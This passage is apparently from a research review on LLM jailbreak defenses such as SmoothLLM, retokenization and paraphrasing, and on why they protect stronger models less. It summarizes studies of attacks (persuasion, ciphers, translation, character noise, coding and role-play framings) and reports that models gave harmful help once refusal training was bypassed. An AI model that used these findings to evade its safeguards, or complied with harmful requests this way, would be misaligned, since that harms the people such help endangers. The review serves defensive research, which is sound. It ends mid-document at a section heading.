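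Zeng and colleagues make a similar comparison. They note that persuasion still worked on 60% of requests to GPT-4 under the best existing defense, more than the 54% that the best rival attack achieved with no defense. Persuasion had up to ten trials, whereas the rival had three rounds. Comparisons between models within a row are better because the attack budget and the judge are the same, but the successful prompts still differ between models.

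In a rerun on newer models, the attack would probably succeed less often even without a defense. In October 2024, Zeng and colleagues noted that it had become less effective in the months since they disclosed it, and they released their data more openly for that reason. If fewer persuasive prompts work without a defense, it takes more requests to tell whether a defense protects one model less than another.

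## Do stronger language models read damaged text better?

Zeng and colleagues' proposed explanation holds only if a stronger model is better at working out what an altered prompt asks for and then answers instead of refusing. Several groups have measured how well models read damaged text, using harmless questions and no attacks. Stronger models usually read it better, especially when the damage is heavy. But models that do equally well on ordinary text can differ widely on damaged text, so capability only partly explains how well a model reads damaged text.

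### Scrambled letters

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters inside words and asked language models to restore the original sentences and to answer multiple-choice questions about scrambled passages. They used text from news quizzes of March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorized.

The heaviest level of scrambling shuffled all the letters of every word, which would turn the request for a poem about studying in the rain into "tireW a torsh mepo tuboa ngysdtui ni eht nira." Other versions shuffled the letters in only 20% or 50% of the words. A milder version kept the first and last letters of each word in place, as in "Wirte a sohrt peom aobut sdutnyig in the rian."

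They scored restoration by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

recovery rate = 1 − (distance from the model's version to the original) / (distance from the scrambled version to the original).

A perfect restoration scores 100%, and a model that makes the text worse scores below zero. Fully scrambled sentences were on average about 135 changes away from the originals, and GPT-4 reduced that to fewer than five.

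The question task needed a different baseline, because a model can often guess the answer without the passage. GPT-4 got 62% right even with the passage's letters replaced by random ones. Cao, Kojima and colleagues therefore measured how much of the passage's benefit remained after scrambling, from 0% (no better than with random letters) to 100% (as good as with the original). The table gives results for five of the models they tested. Text-davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model, and Falcon-180B is an open model with 180 billion parameters.

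| Model | Recovery rate, 20% of words scrambled | Recovery rate, all words | Benefit of passage kept, 20% of words | Benefit of passage kept, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 73% | 95% | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 | 80% | 37% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon-180B | 85% | 13% | 92% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7% | below 0% | 82% | 3% |

The gap between models widens as more words are scrambled. On the question task, GPT-4 was 8 percentage points ahead of Falcon with a fifth of the words scrambled and 59 points ahead with all of them scrambled. The models differ little on lightly scrambled text because nearly all of them can handle it.

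The table also shows why the second task was necessary. With 20% of words scrambled, Llama 2 did very poorly at restoring sentences but still got most of the benefit of having the passage. Evidently it could extract much of the text's meaning even though it was bad at the unusual task of rewriting it.

The table includes the three models on which Zeng and colleagues tested defenses, though perhaps not the same GPT versions. The three differ greatly in how well they read heavily scrambled text, and their ranking fits the explanation.

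The difference was also large on math word problems. Cao, Kojima and colleagues scrambled all the words but left the numerals unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 53% to 30%.

The researchers could not determine why GPT-4 handled scrambled text so well, since OpenAI had disclosed little about how it built the model. One of their experiments suggests that training on scrambled text can matter more than model size. After they further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Wikipedia text that contained scrambled words, it restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180B, a model about 14 times as large.

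### Typos in newer models

Scrambling keeps every letter of a word, but SmoothLLM can overwrite letters. The typo test in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what SmoothLLM does. It alters 10% of the words, either by replacing one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, common sense and grade-school math.

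| Model | Clean text | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

OpenAI's models lost 5 to 9 points when letters were swapped, while the small open models lost 13 to 17. But GPT-5.4, from 2026, was hardly more robust than GPT-4o, from 2024. GPT-5.4 lost more points when it reasoned at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. They tested the OpenAI models on only 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a few points between these models may be due to chance.

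Some of the losses have little to do with reading ability. A typo in a number usually produces another valid number, and no reader, however capable, can tell what the original was. Among math problems that the four open models had solved undamaged, swapped letters or digits made the answer wrong 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. When Zhu and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correct the text before a small model answered, accuracy improved in only one of four conditions.

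Tasks that depend on every detail also exaggerate how badly typos affect understanding. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), larger models generally scored higher but still lost accuracy to typos, most of all on reasoning tasks. But the Qwen models' accuracy barely changed under 10% noise when they only had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Recognizing what a prompt asks for is probably closer to that task than to solving a math problem, so a model may understand a damaged request even when it would make mistakes on an equally damaged exam question.

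### Unusual tokens

The evidence is more direct for retokenization. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three open chat models oddly split prompts from 20 benchmarks. They split the text either into single characters or in a way chosen at random from all those finer than normal. None of the models received extra training for this.

The middle column below shows each model's average benchmark score with normal tokens. The other columns show the share of its normal performance that the model kept.

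| Model | Kept, random splits | Average score, normal tokens | Kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 76% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 73% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 68% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are generally more robust. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this is evidence about capability, not size. The comparison also covers only three models, from three developers with different training methods. Even if robustness were unrelated to capability, the rankings by capability and robustness would match one time in six.

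The percentages for OLMo overstate its performance, because guessing alone gets some multiple-choice answers right. On one set of hard science questions, where guessing would yield about 25%, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77% to 32% with single characters, while Qwen's fell from 86% to 84%.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely they split the text, using the same merge-skipping technique as Jain and colleagues' defense. Performance generally declined as the pieces got smaller. A defender can therefore still make a prompt harder to read by skipping more merges, but a model like Qwen-2.5 loses less than a tenth of its performance even when the text is split into single characters.

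### How models put the words back together

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how three models process text split into single characters. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates an internal representation of every token. Yang and colleagues translated these representations back into vocabulary items and found many of the original whole words, although the models had received only single characters.

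The models also used the words they had rebuilt. When Yang and colleagues removed the component of the representation that matched each word, starting in the early layers, accuracy fell sharply. Removing it only from later layers did little harm, presumably because the model had already used the word by then.

How early a model rebuilds split words may partly explain how well it reads damaged text. Llama-3.2-3B rebuilt only about a quarter of the words in its early layers, and it lost 36 points on a set of easy science questions when words were split into single characters. Gemma-2-9B rebuilt most words early and lost 3.5 points. But Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3 points, even though the method for detecting rebuilt words never found much more than half of them. The number of rebuilt words detected in a model is therefore a poor guide to robustness across model families.

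A model can also read a damaged prompt but fail to reply sensibly. Zheng and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have learned only to continue text. When prompts were split into single characters, the base models produced near-gibberish. For example, the reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated oddly split words correctly 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the chat version (92.0%).

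Neither the base model nor the instruction-tuned version, which was also trained on example requests and replies, could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues infer that both can interpret the text but process it as if it were full of typos. A base model continues text in the same style, so it reproduces the apparent typos. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently however the request is written.

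Researchers tested this by training a small base model in several ways. Ordinary instruction tuning worked, and so did a plain layout that labeled the question and the answer. When they ran the request and the reply together with no marker between them, the share of common English words in the output fell from 79% to 7%. The model has to learn that the reply is a separate turn and can differ in style from the prompt.

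This explains why chat models in general tolerate odd tokens, but not why some tolerate them better than others, since Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all had this kind of training.

### Why scrambled words stay readable

A scrambled word is ambiguous only if its letters can also form another word. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) counted how often this happens in the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts with about 1.09 million distinct words. If the first and last letters stay in place, only 0.12% of those words become indistinguishable from another, as "form" and "from" do. If all the letters can move, the share is 1.27%.

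The second figure understates the problem, because some of the colliding words are very common, such as "who" and "how" or "there" and "three". A reader needs context to tell these apart, and context is nearly always enough. Sperduti and Moreo removed the ambiguous word from each sentence and had BERT, a small language model from 2018, choose between the candidates. It picked the right word about 97% of the time in both versions of the test. It did badly only on a few pairs of words that fit similar sentences, such as "spectre" and "sceptre".

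BERT received the rest of each sentence undamaged, which made the test easier than reading a fully scrambled prompt. The test covered only English text and one kind of damage, reordered letters. Still, it shows that scrambling removes much less information than it appears to, and that even a small model can use context to fill in most of what is missing.

Models may not always use the words around a damaged word to read it. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled single words in sentences and measured how closely a model's internal representation of each scrambled word matched that of the original. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The match became almost perfect by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about half the maximum when all of them were. Blanking out the rest of the sentence made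 almost no difference to either result.

These findings are compatible, because Wang and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters. Long words seldom have the same letters as another word, so a model can identify them from their letters alone. Context matters more for short words like "who" and "how", which are anagrams of each other.

In the largest Llama model, the representations of heavily scrambled words unexpectedly moved toward the original word and then away from it again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may treat such a string as an unrelated word instead of matching it to the original. A larger model is therefore not better in every respect at recovering a badly damaged word, though matching the original word internally is not the same as understanding the prompt.

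### Capability, size and training

*TokSuite* (2025) compares versions of one Llama design with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, keeping most other factors the same. Average accuracy on clean text rose from 78% to 87% to 93%, but sensitivity to most kinds of altered text stayed nearly the same. Only resistance to noise improved a little.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on text randomly split into tokens, in many languages, and found that the larger models did modestly better. On a reading task, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 14.6% of its normal performance, the 8-billion model 12.0% and the 14-billion model 10.8%. On math problems, the loss fell from 21.1% to 16.2%, although the three models did about equally well on normally split text.

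Differences between model families are much larger. Across six tasks in 27 languages, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had nearly the same average score with normal tokenization, 63.9% and 64.7%. When the text was split into tokens at random, Llama lost 23.8% of its performance and Qwen lost 11.4%. When it was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0% and 16.1%. The two models are similar in size and overall capability, so neither factor can explain a gap that wide.

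The developers' choice of training data is a plausible cause. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text with randomly varied token splits. The models became much better at predicting oddly split text and slightly worse at predicting normal text. Ghosh and Jyothi got a weaker result when they briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions with varied splits. Its accuracy on randomly split text rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but its accuracy on normal text rose just as much, so the relative loss from random splitting did not shrink.

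The effect of unusual token splits also varies by language. In one test, Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits that increased the number of tokens by at most 5%. Compared with normal tokens, these splits lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.9% on English questions, from 78.9% to 71.1% on Hungarian ones, and from 45.6% to 41.1% on Basque ones. Models were generally more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

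The tests of retokenization as a defense used English, the language in which it is least likely to impair a model's performance. It might disrupt more attacks in Basque, but it would also disrupt more legitimate requests. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Tamil and Gujarati into nearly single characters, so retokenization has few other ways to split them and would change little.

### What this means for each defense

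**Retokenization** has the strongest support. Recent chat models read oddly split English with little loss, and the better ones tend to lose least. In the scrambling results, Llama 2 was by far the worst reader of the three models that Zeng and colleagues tested, and GPT-4 was the best, which matches how much retokenization protected each of them. The match is only suggestive, because the GPT prompts apparently had spaces inserted inside words, which neither scrambling nor splitting tokens reproduces.

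Stronger models also read through random character changes more easily, but only up to a point. At a setting of 20%, SmoothLLM changes about two-thirds of five-letter words, far more than the 10% of words changed in the main typo test. When Zhu and colleagues put typos in 30% of the words, the average accuracy of the small open models fell from 74% to below 40%. A strong model should have its greatest advantage on text this damaged, yet in Zeng and colleagues' results, character changes protected Llama 2 no better than the GPT models. How well a model reads damaged text is therefore not enough to predict how well SmoothLLM will work.

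Random dropping removes whole tokens, often leaving no letters from which to rebuild a word. A model can sometimes infer the missing word from the others, but skill at reading misspellings doesn't help. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on several kinds of damaged text. Deleting words or replacing them with filler words such as "the" hurt accuracy most, while shuffling the letters inside words hurt it less.

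**Paraphrasing** does no damage of this kind, so an advantage in reading damaged text cannot explain why it protected Llama 2 better than GPT-4.

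## If the model recovers the request, why does it not refuse?

A model capable enough to understand a garbled prompt could also recognize that the request is harmful and refuse it, in which case better reading would help the defender. Tests of reading ability do not show whether this happens, because they use harmless questions that no model has a reason to refuse.

### Three conditions for a successful attack

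An altered copy of a persuasive jailbreak produces harmful help only if three things happen. The model has to recover the request, the persuasive framing has to survive the alteration, and the model then has to comply. If *r* is the chance of recovery, *f* the chance that the framing survives in a copy the model can read, and *c* the chance of compliance after that, the copy succeeds with probability

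*r* × *f* × *c*.

Random character changes mainly lower *r*. Paraphrasing keeps the text fluent, so it has to work by lowering *f* or *c*. A weak model may seem protected because it can't recover the request and answers with nonsense. It would do the same with a harmless request damaged to the same degree.

The figures in the table below are invented. They assume that the framing always survives (*f* = 1) and that the wrapper takes a vote over ten copies, as SmoothLLM does. The attack succeeds only if the model gives harmful answers to at least six copies, because a tie counts as a failed attack.

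| Invented model | Recovery | Compliance | One copy succeeds | Attack wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader | 40% | 70% | 28% | 3% |
| Strong reader | 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Strong reader that refuses well | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.01% |

With compliance held at 70%, better reading makes a single copy about 2.4 times as likely to succeed but the whole attack about 23 times as likely. The vote magnifies the difference because the attack succeeds half the time when each copy succeeds about 55% of the time, and one model's rate per copy is below 55% while the other's is above it. Retokenization involves no vote, so attacks would succeed 28% of the time against the weaker reader and 66.5% of the time against the stronger one.

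A strong reader can offset the risk of recovering more requests by refusing more of them. To be as safe as the weak reader, it would have to comply with about 29% of the requests it recovers, instead of 70%.

The example treats all requests alike, so it may overstate how decisive the vote is. Suppose instead that a model always complies with 70% of requests when it understands them and never with the other 30%. The vote then lets through about 12% of attacks on the weak reader and 70% on the strong one. If the strong reader always complies with only 10% of requests, the vote lets through about 10% of attacks rather than almost none, because voting cannot block a request that the model never refuses.

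The example also assumes that the judge counts an answer as a jailbreak only if it gives real harmful help. SmoothLLM's original phrase list would count nonsense as a jailbreak too. The weak model refuses only 12% of copies (30% of the 40% it recovers), so the vote would almost always be "jailbreak". About a third of the answers sent to the user would be harmful, and the rest would be nonsense. In the variant from Robey and colleagues that can return the answer to the unaltered prompt, the model's failure to recover the request from altered copies would give almost no protection.

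### Protection through confusion

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 harmful requests, provides cases of models that seem safe because they cannot read a prompt. It also tested eight models on versions of the requests rewritten in 20 ways. When the requests were encoded with four simple ciphers, most models produced nonsense, which counts as not complying. Compliance fell by 14 to 68 percentage points on seven of the models. GPT-4o complied less often with two of the encodings but 12 and 16 points more often with the other two, possibly because it was better at following complex instructions.

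The results for translated requests more clearly separate a model's ability to read a request from its tendency to refuse it. Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi are much rarer than English in training data, and the models differed in their proficiency in these languages.

| Model | Compliance, English | Compliance, average of the three languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 22% |
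| Vicuna-7B | 35% | 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 55% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% |

OpenChat, Mistral and Vicuna struggled with these languages, so they complied less. The Llama 3 models, Gemma and GPT-3.5 could converse in them but refused much less often than in English. GPT-4o refused about as often as in English. Translation is not a perturbation defense, but the pattern fits the three-step account. Models that understood the languages better gave more harmful help, except for GPT-4o, whose refusals carried over from English.

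Low compliance with encoded requests is still hard to interpret on much newer models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) applied the same 20 rewritings to 17 systems. Two Claude models complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in cipher and GPT-5.5 with about 5%, but small open models were in the same range. Latif and colleagues warn that the models may have failed to decode the request or to write the answer in the expected cipher, so low compliance does not establish that they refused.

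One way to tell confusion from refusal is to send harmless requests in the same disguise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way. Mistral-7B could not read one typographic disguise at all and refused every request in it, harmful or harmless, so a test with only harmful requests would have given it a perfect score.

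### Can noise weaken refusal?

The worked example treats compliance as a fixed property of the model, but damaging a prompt may also change how readily the model refuses it. The most extensive measurements come from *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, November 2024), which tested 17 open models and variants from eight families, with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o in an appendix.

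They used 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, without any jailbreak, and altered each one at random 25 times. Some alterations changed, inserted or deleted single characters throughout the request, and others inserted one unbroken string of random characters. The noise was always 5% of the request's length. In the main experiments the models always chose the most likely next token, so differences between answers came only from the alterations.

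A trained classifier judged the answers. It made mistakes, so Vega and colleagues checked 1,220 sets of 25 answers by hand and used the results to set a cutoff for each kind of alteration. An attack counted as successful if at least one, two or three of the 25 answers complied, depending on the cutoff.

The most effective alteration raised this rate by about 11 to 21 points on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, which had all been safety-trained. The table shows the average rise for each kind of noise.

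| Model | Success rate, unaltered request | Rise with inserted strings | Rise with character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 4 points | 7 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 5 points | 14 points |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 7 points | 20 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 2 points | 12 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 10 points | 19 points |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 18 points | 20 points |

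Character changes had more effect than inserted strings on all of these models, often at least twice as much. Vega and colleagues suggest that character changes disturb the tokens of the request itself. This may produce a sequence that the model can still read but that differs from what it saw in safety training. An inserted string leaves most of the request's tokens unchanged. More character noise tended to raise the success rate further, while longer inserted strings made little difference.

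Larger models tended to be safer. Averaged over all six alterations, the attack success rate fell from 56% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna to 46% on the 13-billion-parameter version. But Phi 3 Medium was less safe than the two smaller versions of Phi 3, and Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters was less safe than the version with 1.5 billion.

Noise also did not weaken the refusals of larger models more than those of smaller ones. Compared with the unaltered requests, it raised the success rate by about 14 points on both versions of Vicuna. The increase was 23 points on the smallest Qwen 2 and 14 on the largest, and 18 points on the smallest Phi 3 and 19 on the largest. If perturbation defenses protect stronger models less, these results don't suggest that the reason is greater sensitivity of their refusals to noise.

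### Noise or just more attempts?

The rises also overstate the effect of noise, because the altered requests had 25 attempts and the unaltered ones had one. Vega and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, letting the models choose their words with some randomness and giving the unaltered requests 25 attempts too. On Llama 3 8B, repetition alone raised the success rate from 24% to 39%, close to the 40% that the best alteration had achieved without this randomness. Character changes added only another 2.5 points on average, and on five of the eight models in this comparison they made success less likely than repetition alone did.

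That comparison is somewhat biased against the altered requests, though, because an unaltered request counted as a success after one compliant answer, while a request with character changes needed two or three. When one was enough for both, character changes still added about 12 points on Llama 3 8B and 19 on Phi 3 Small. But the hand checks had shown that, with this looser cutoff, the classifier wrongly counted a success for 16% to 20% of the requests with character changes that had received no harmful answer. Noise probably weakens refusal on some models, but it is hard to tell by how much.

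A few harmful answers in 25 attempts would rarely defeat a majority vote. A model that complies with three of 25 altered copies has a 12% chance of complying with any one copy, so an attack would succeed against a ten-copy vote about once in 2,500 times. The danger is greater when a jailbreak has already raised the compliance rate close to half, or when the defense relies on a single altered prompt.

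SORRY-Bench gives a rough estimate of the effect of a single attempt. Misspelling the requests changed compliance by between −2 and +12 points across the eight models, with the largest rise on Gemma-7B. Compliance rose by 5 points on GPT-4o and only 1 point on Llama-3-70B.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that unusual token splits can also get a readable request past a model's refusal training. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM against an attack on 100 prompts. The defense raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 86% to 95%, made no difference on a Gemini model, and lowered the rate by 4 points on a small Gemma model.

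Other kinds of altered text make models refuse more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced letters with look-alike characters, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests, up from 92%. It also refused 99% of harmless ones, up from 10%, although it could usually decode the text. Most of that increase came from the surrounding instructions, which told the model to expect an encoding. With the same instructions around normal text, it refused 83% of harmless requests.

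A second disguise lowered refusals instead. Llama-3.1-8B could read it perfectly but refused only 59% of harmful requests, and Tülu-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 44%. Altered text can therefore raise or lower refusal rates, even on the same model.

Fewer refusals do not always mean proportionally more harmful help. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports two versions of role-play prompts that models refused equally often, about 24% of the time, but one produced harmful help in 50.5% of cases and the other in 65.8%. A test of a perturbation defense therefore has to check what the model wrote, not just whether it refused.

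### Why refusal may generalize less well than understanding

The usual explanation is mismatched generalization, one of two causes of safety training failure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). A model learns to understand language from an enormous range of text, including text with typos and odd formatting. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), it learns to refuse from relatively limited data and may overfit to the patterns there. The model can therefore understand a damaged prompt without having learned to refuse prompts like it.

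The other failure is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a prompt can strengthen the first aim until it outweighs the second. This failure fits persuasive prompts better because they use ordinary language and give the model a reason to help. A persuasive prompt with random character changes could exploit both failures at once.

Mismatched generalization can explain why defenses fail more on stronger models only if the gap between understanding and refusal grows with capability. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) argues that it does, because scale improves a model's grasp of language and its ability to follow instructions, while safety training may not keep up. The survey calls the remedy "safety-capability parity", which means making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as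 the model they protect.

The two-failure explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "prominent" and describes the reasons safeguards fail as "insufficiently understood". The results on model size and on translated requests suggest that the gap need not grow. A developer can improve refusal as well as understanding, and GPT-4o's steady refusals across languages suggest that OpenAI had done so for that model.

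Some of the most direct evidence on how training affects the gap comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested Tülu-3 at successive stages of its training. They measured how much more often it refused harmful requests than harmless ones. This difference grew from 55 to 80 percentage points for plain text and from 20 to 46 points for text with look-alike characters. Training therefore improved results about equally for both kinds of text, and the gap between them stayed at about 35 points in this one model.

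Safe behavior may also be inherently harder to generalize. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to carry out tasks while avoiding or handling risks. For a simple class of control problems, they proved that the best safe behavior can change more sharply from one task to the next than the best behavior that ignores safety. A rule that changes sharply is harder to learn from examples. In one of their experiments, a language model learned to imitate a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on the training tasks, but it imitated the safe one less well on new tasks.

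Refusing a damaged prompt is a different problem, so this is only an analogy. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) also provides a counterexample from agents, in which a model trained to respect the limits of its authorization kept respecting them when the permission was reworded. The model also used wider permissions when given them, so it had not simply become more cautious.

### Recognizing harm and acting on it

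A model may also recover a request without treating it as harmful, or treat it as harmful and still answer. Researchers can look for these cases in the model's internal activity, where one pattern tracks how harmful a prompt is and another tracks refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two patterns are separable. One attack in the paper weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern intact. Another weakened both, so the model represented harmful prompts much like harmless ones.

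*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models tested. *SpecCloak* (2026) describes later research in which some jailbreaks suppressed refusal even though the model still internally judged the request harmful. In that research, role-play also weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

These experiments tested jailbreaks rather than random perturbation. If perturbation obscured the cues a model uses to recognize harm but left the rest of the request readable, it would raise compliance, much as a jailbreak does. Measuring both signals on perturbed prompts would test this, ideally with weak and strong models from the same family.

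### Capability and compliance in newer models

However well a model reads, a single altered copy cannot succeed more often than the model complies with the requests it understands, unless the damage itself weakens refusal. Compliance rates with persuasive prompts are therefore a rough ceiling on what an attacker can gain from better reading. Latif and colleagues measured these rates in 2026, using five persuasion techniques from SORRY-Bench:

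| Model | Compliance, plain request | Compliance, persuasive request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 88% |

The three large models complied much less often than the small ones, even though they presumably understood the arguments at least as well. On average, persuasion had no effect on GPT-5.5. Even if it read every damaged copy perfectly, a persuasive prompt should succeed on only about one copy in six. The same calculation gives almost one in two for Claude Opus 4.8, so strong models differ a good deal in how much an attacker could gain from their reading ability.

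More reasoning, however, made some models less safe. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with step-by-step "thinking" turned off and on, without changing the models' parameters. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers from 32% to 41% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The increase in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 18% to 20%, was small enough to be due to chance. The larger models were still much safer than the smallest, which gave unsafe answers 47% of the time even without thinking.

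## Do later tests show the same pattern, and what else could explain it?

Later tests show part of the pattern Zeng and colleagues reported. SmoothLLM protected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 in two of three comparisons, and the third result is probably a scoring error. But another group that tested the same kinds of defense did not find the larger gap in the original table, between Llama 2 and the GPT models. Results for newer open models vary widely, and the kind of attack, the model's safety training and the scoring method seem to explain much of that variation.

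### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared again

Three papers tested SmoothLLM on both models, with attacks that do not depend on an exact string. Robey and colleagues used PAIR, in which one language model writes fluent jailbreak prompts for another. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, used an attack that presents a harmful request as a coding task. Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, a paper from January of that year, told the models to answer like a drunk person. The attack success rates were:

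| Attack | GPT-3.5, no defense | GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM | GPT-4, no defense | GPT-4, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 76% | 12% | 50% | 25% |
| Coding task (swap changes) | 84% | 82% | 86% | 52% |
| Drunk style | 45% | 12% | 21% | 17% |

OpenAI introduced GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The coding test used versions of the two models from June and November 2023, and the drunk-style test used versions from November 2023 and January 2024.

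In the PAIR test, SmoothLLM lowered the success rate by 64 percentage points on GPT-3.5 but by only 25 on GPT-4. These figures come from the paper's appendix and amount to about a sixfold reduction for GPT-3.5, whereas the main text reports a 29-fold reduction. The main text may refer to the best of several settings, while the appendix uses a single one, with ten copies and 5% of the characters changed.

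The gap between the two models may have more to do with the prompts than with the models' ability to read damaged text. Robey and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a reference language model rates as very improbable. The filter doesn't use the protected model, so that model's ability to read damaged text cannot affect the result. Yet the filter lowered PAIR's success rate from 76% to 15% on GPT-3.5, but only from 50% to 43% on GPT-4. The prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5 were evidently much more improbable than those that had worked on GPT-4. Improbable prompts may also be easier to disrupt with small changes, in which case SmoothLLM would have disrupted more of them on any model.

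The drunk-style test avoids this problem because it put the same instruction before every request, so both models received the same prompts. SmoothLLM's reduction was 33 points on GPT-3.5 and 4 on GPT-4, a gap of 29 points (95% interval roughly 13 to 45, if the runs are independent). GPT-4 started from a lower rate, but that rate could still have fallen much further. This is better evidence of a difference between the two models than anything in Zeng and colleagues' SmoothLLM results, although it comes from one attack and 100 requests.

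### The coding exception

The coding test suggests the opposite. Ren and colleagues apparently tested the perturbation defenses on 50 requests, and the table gives the full results.

| Model | Version from | No defense | Paraphrasing | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | 84% | 84% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 86% | 84% | 34% | 52% | 40% |
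| Claude 1 | 2023 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 2023 | 86% | 80% | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| CodeLlama-70B | January 2024 | 86% | 74% | 82% | 86% | 84% |

Random character changes lowered the success rate by 34 to 52 points on GPT-4 and by at most 4 points on any other model. Taken at face value, this would refute the claim that stronger models get less protection.

Ren and colleagues have a simpler explanation. SmoothLLM searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal", and GPT-4 tended to use these phrases even in harmful answers. SmoothLLM therefore counted many of GPT-4's harmful answers as refusals.

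The error may have affected the final score as well as the vote. Ren and colleagues evaluated SmoothLLM with the original paper's method, which uses the same kind of phrase list to decide whether an attack succeeded. If GPT-4 wrote ten harmful answers that all included a legal warning, SmoothLLM would return one of them, and the attack would count as blocked in the table.

Paraphrasing, which involves no such vote, lowered GPT-4's rate by only 2 points. It had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 or Claude 1 either, so the coding attack offers little evidence that defenses work better on weaker models. Its largest reduction was 12 points, or six of 50 requests, on CodeLlama-70B.

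### Llama 2 no longer stands out

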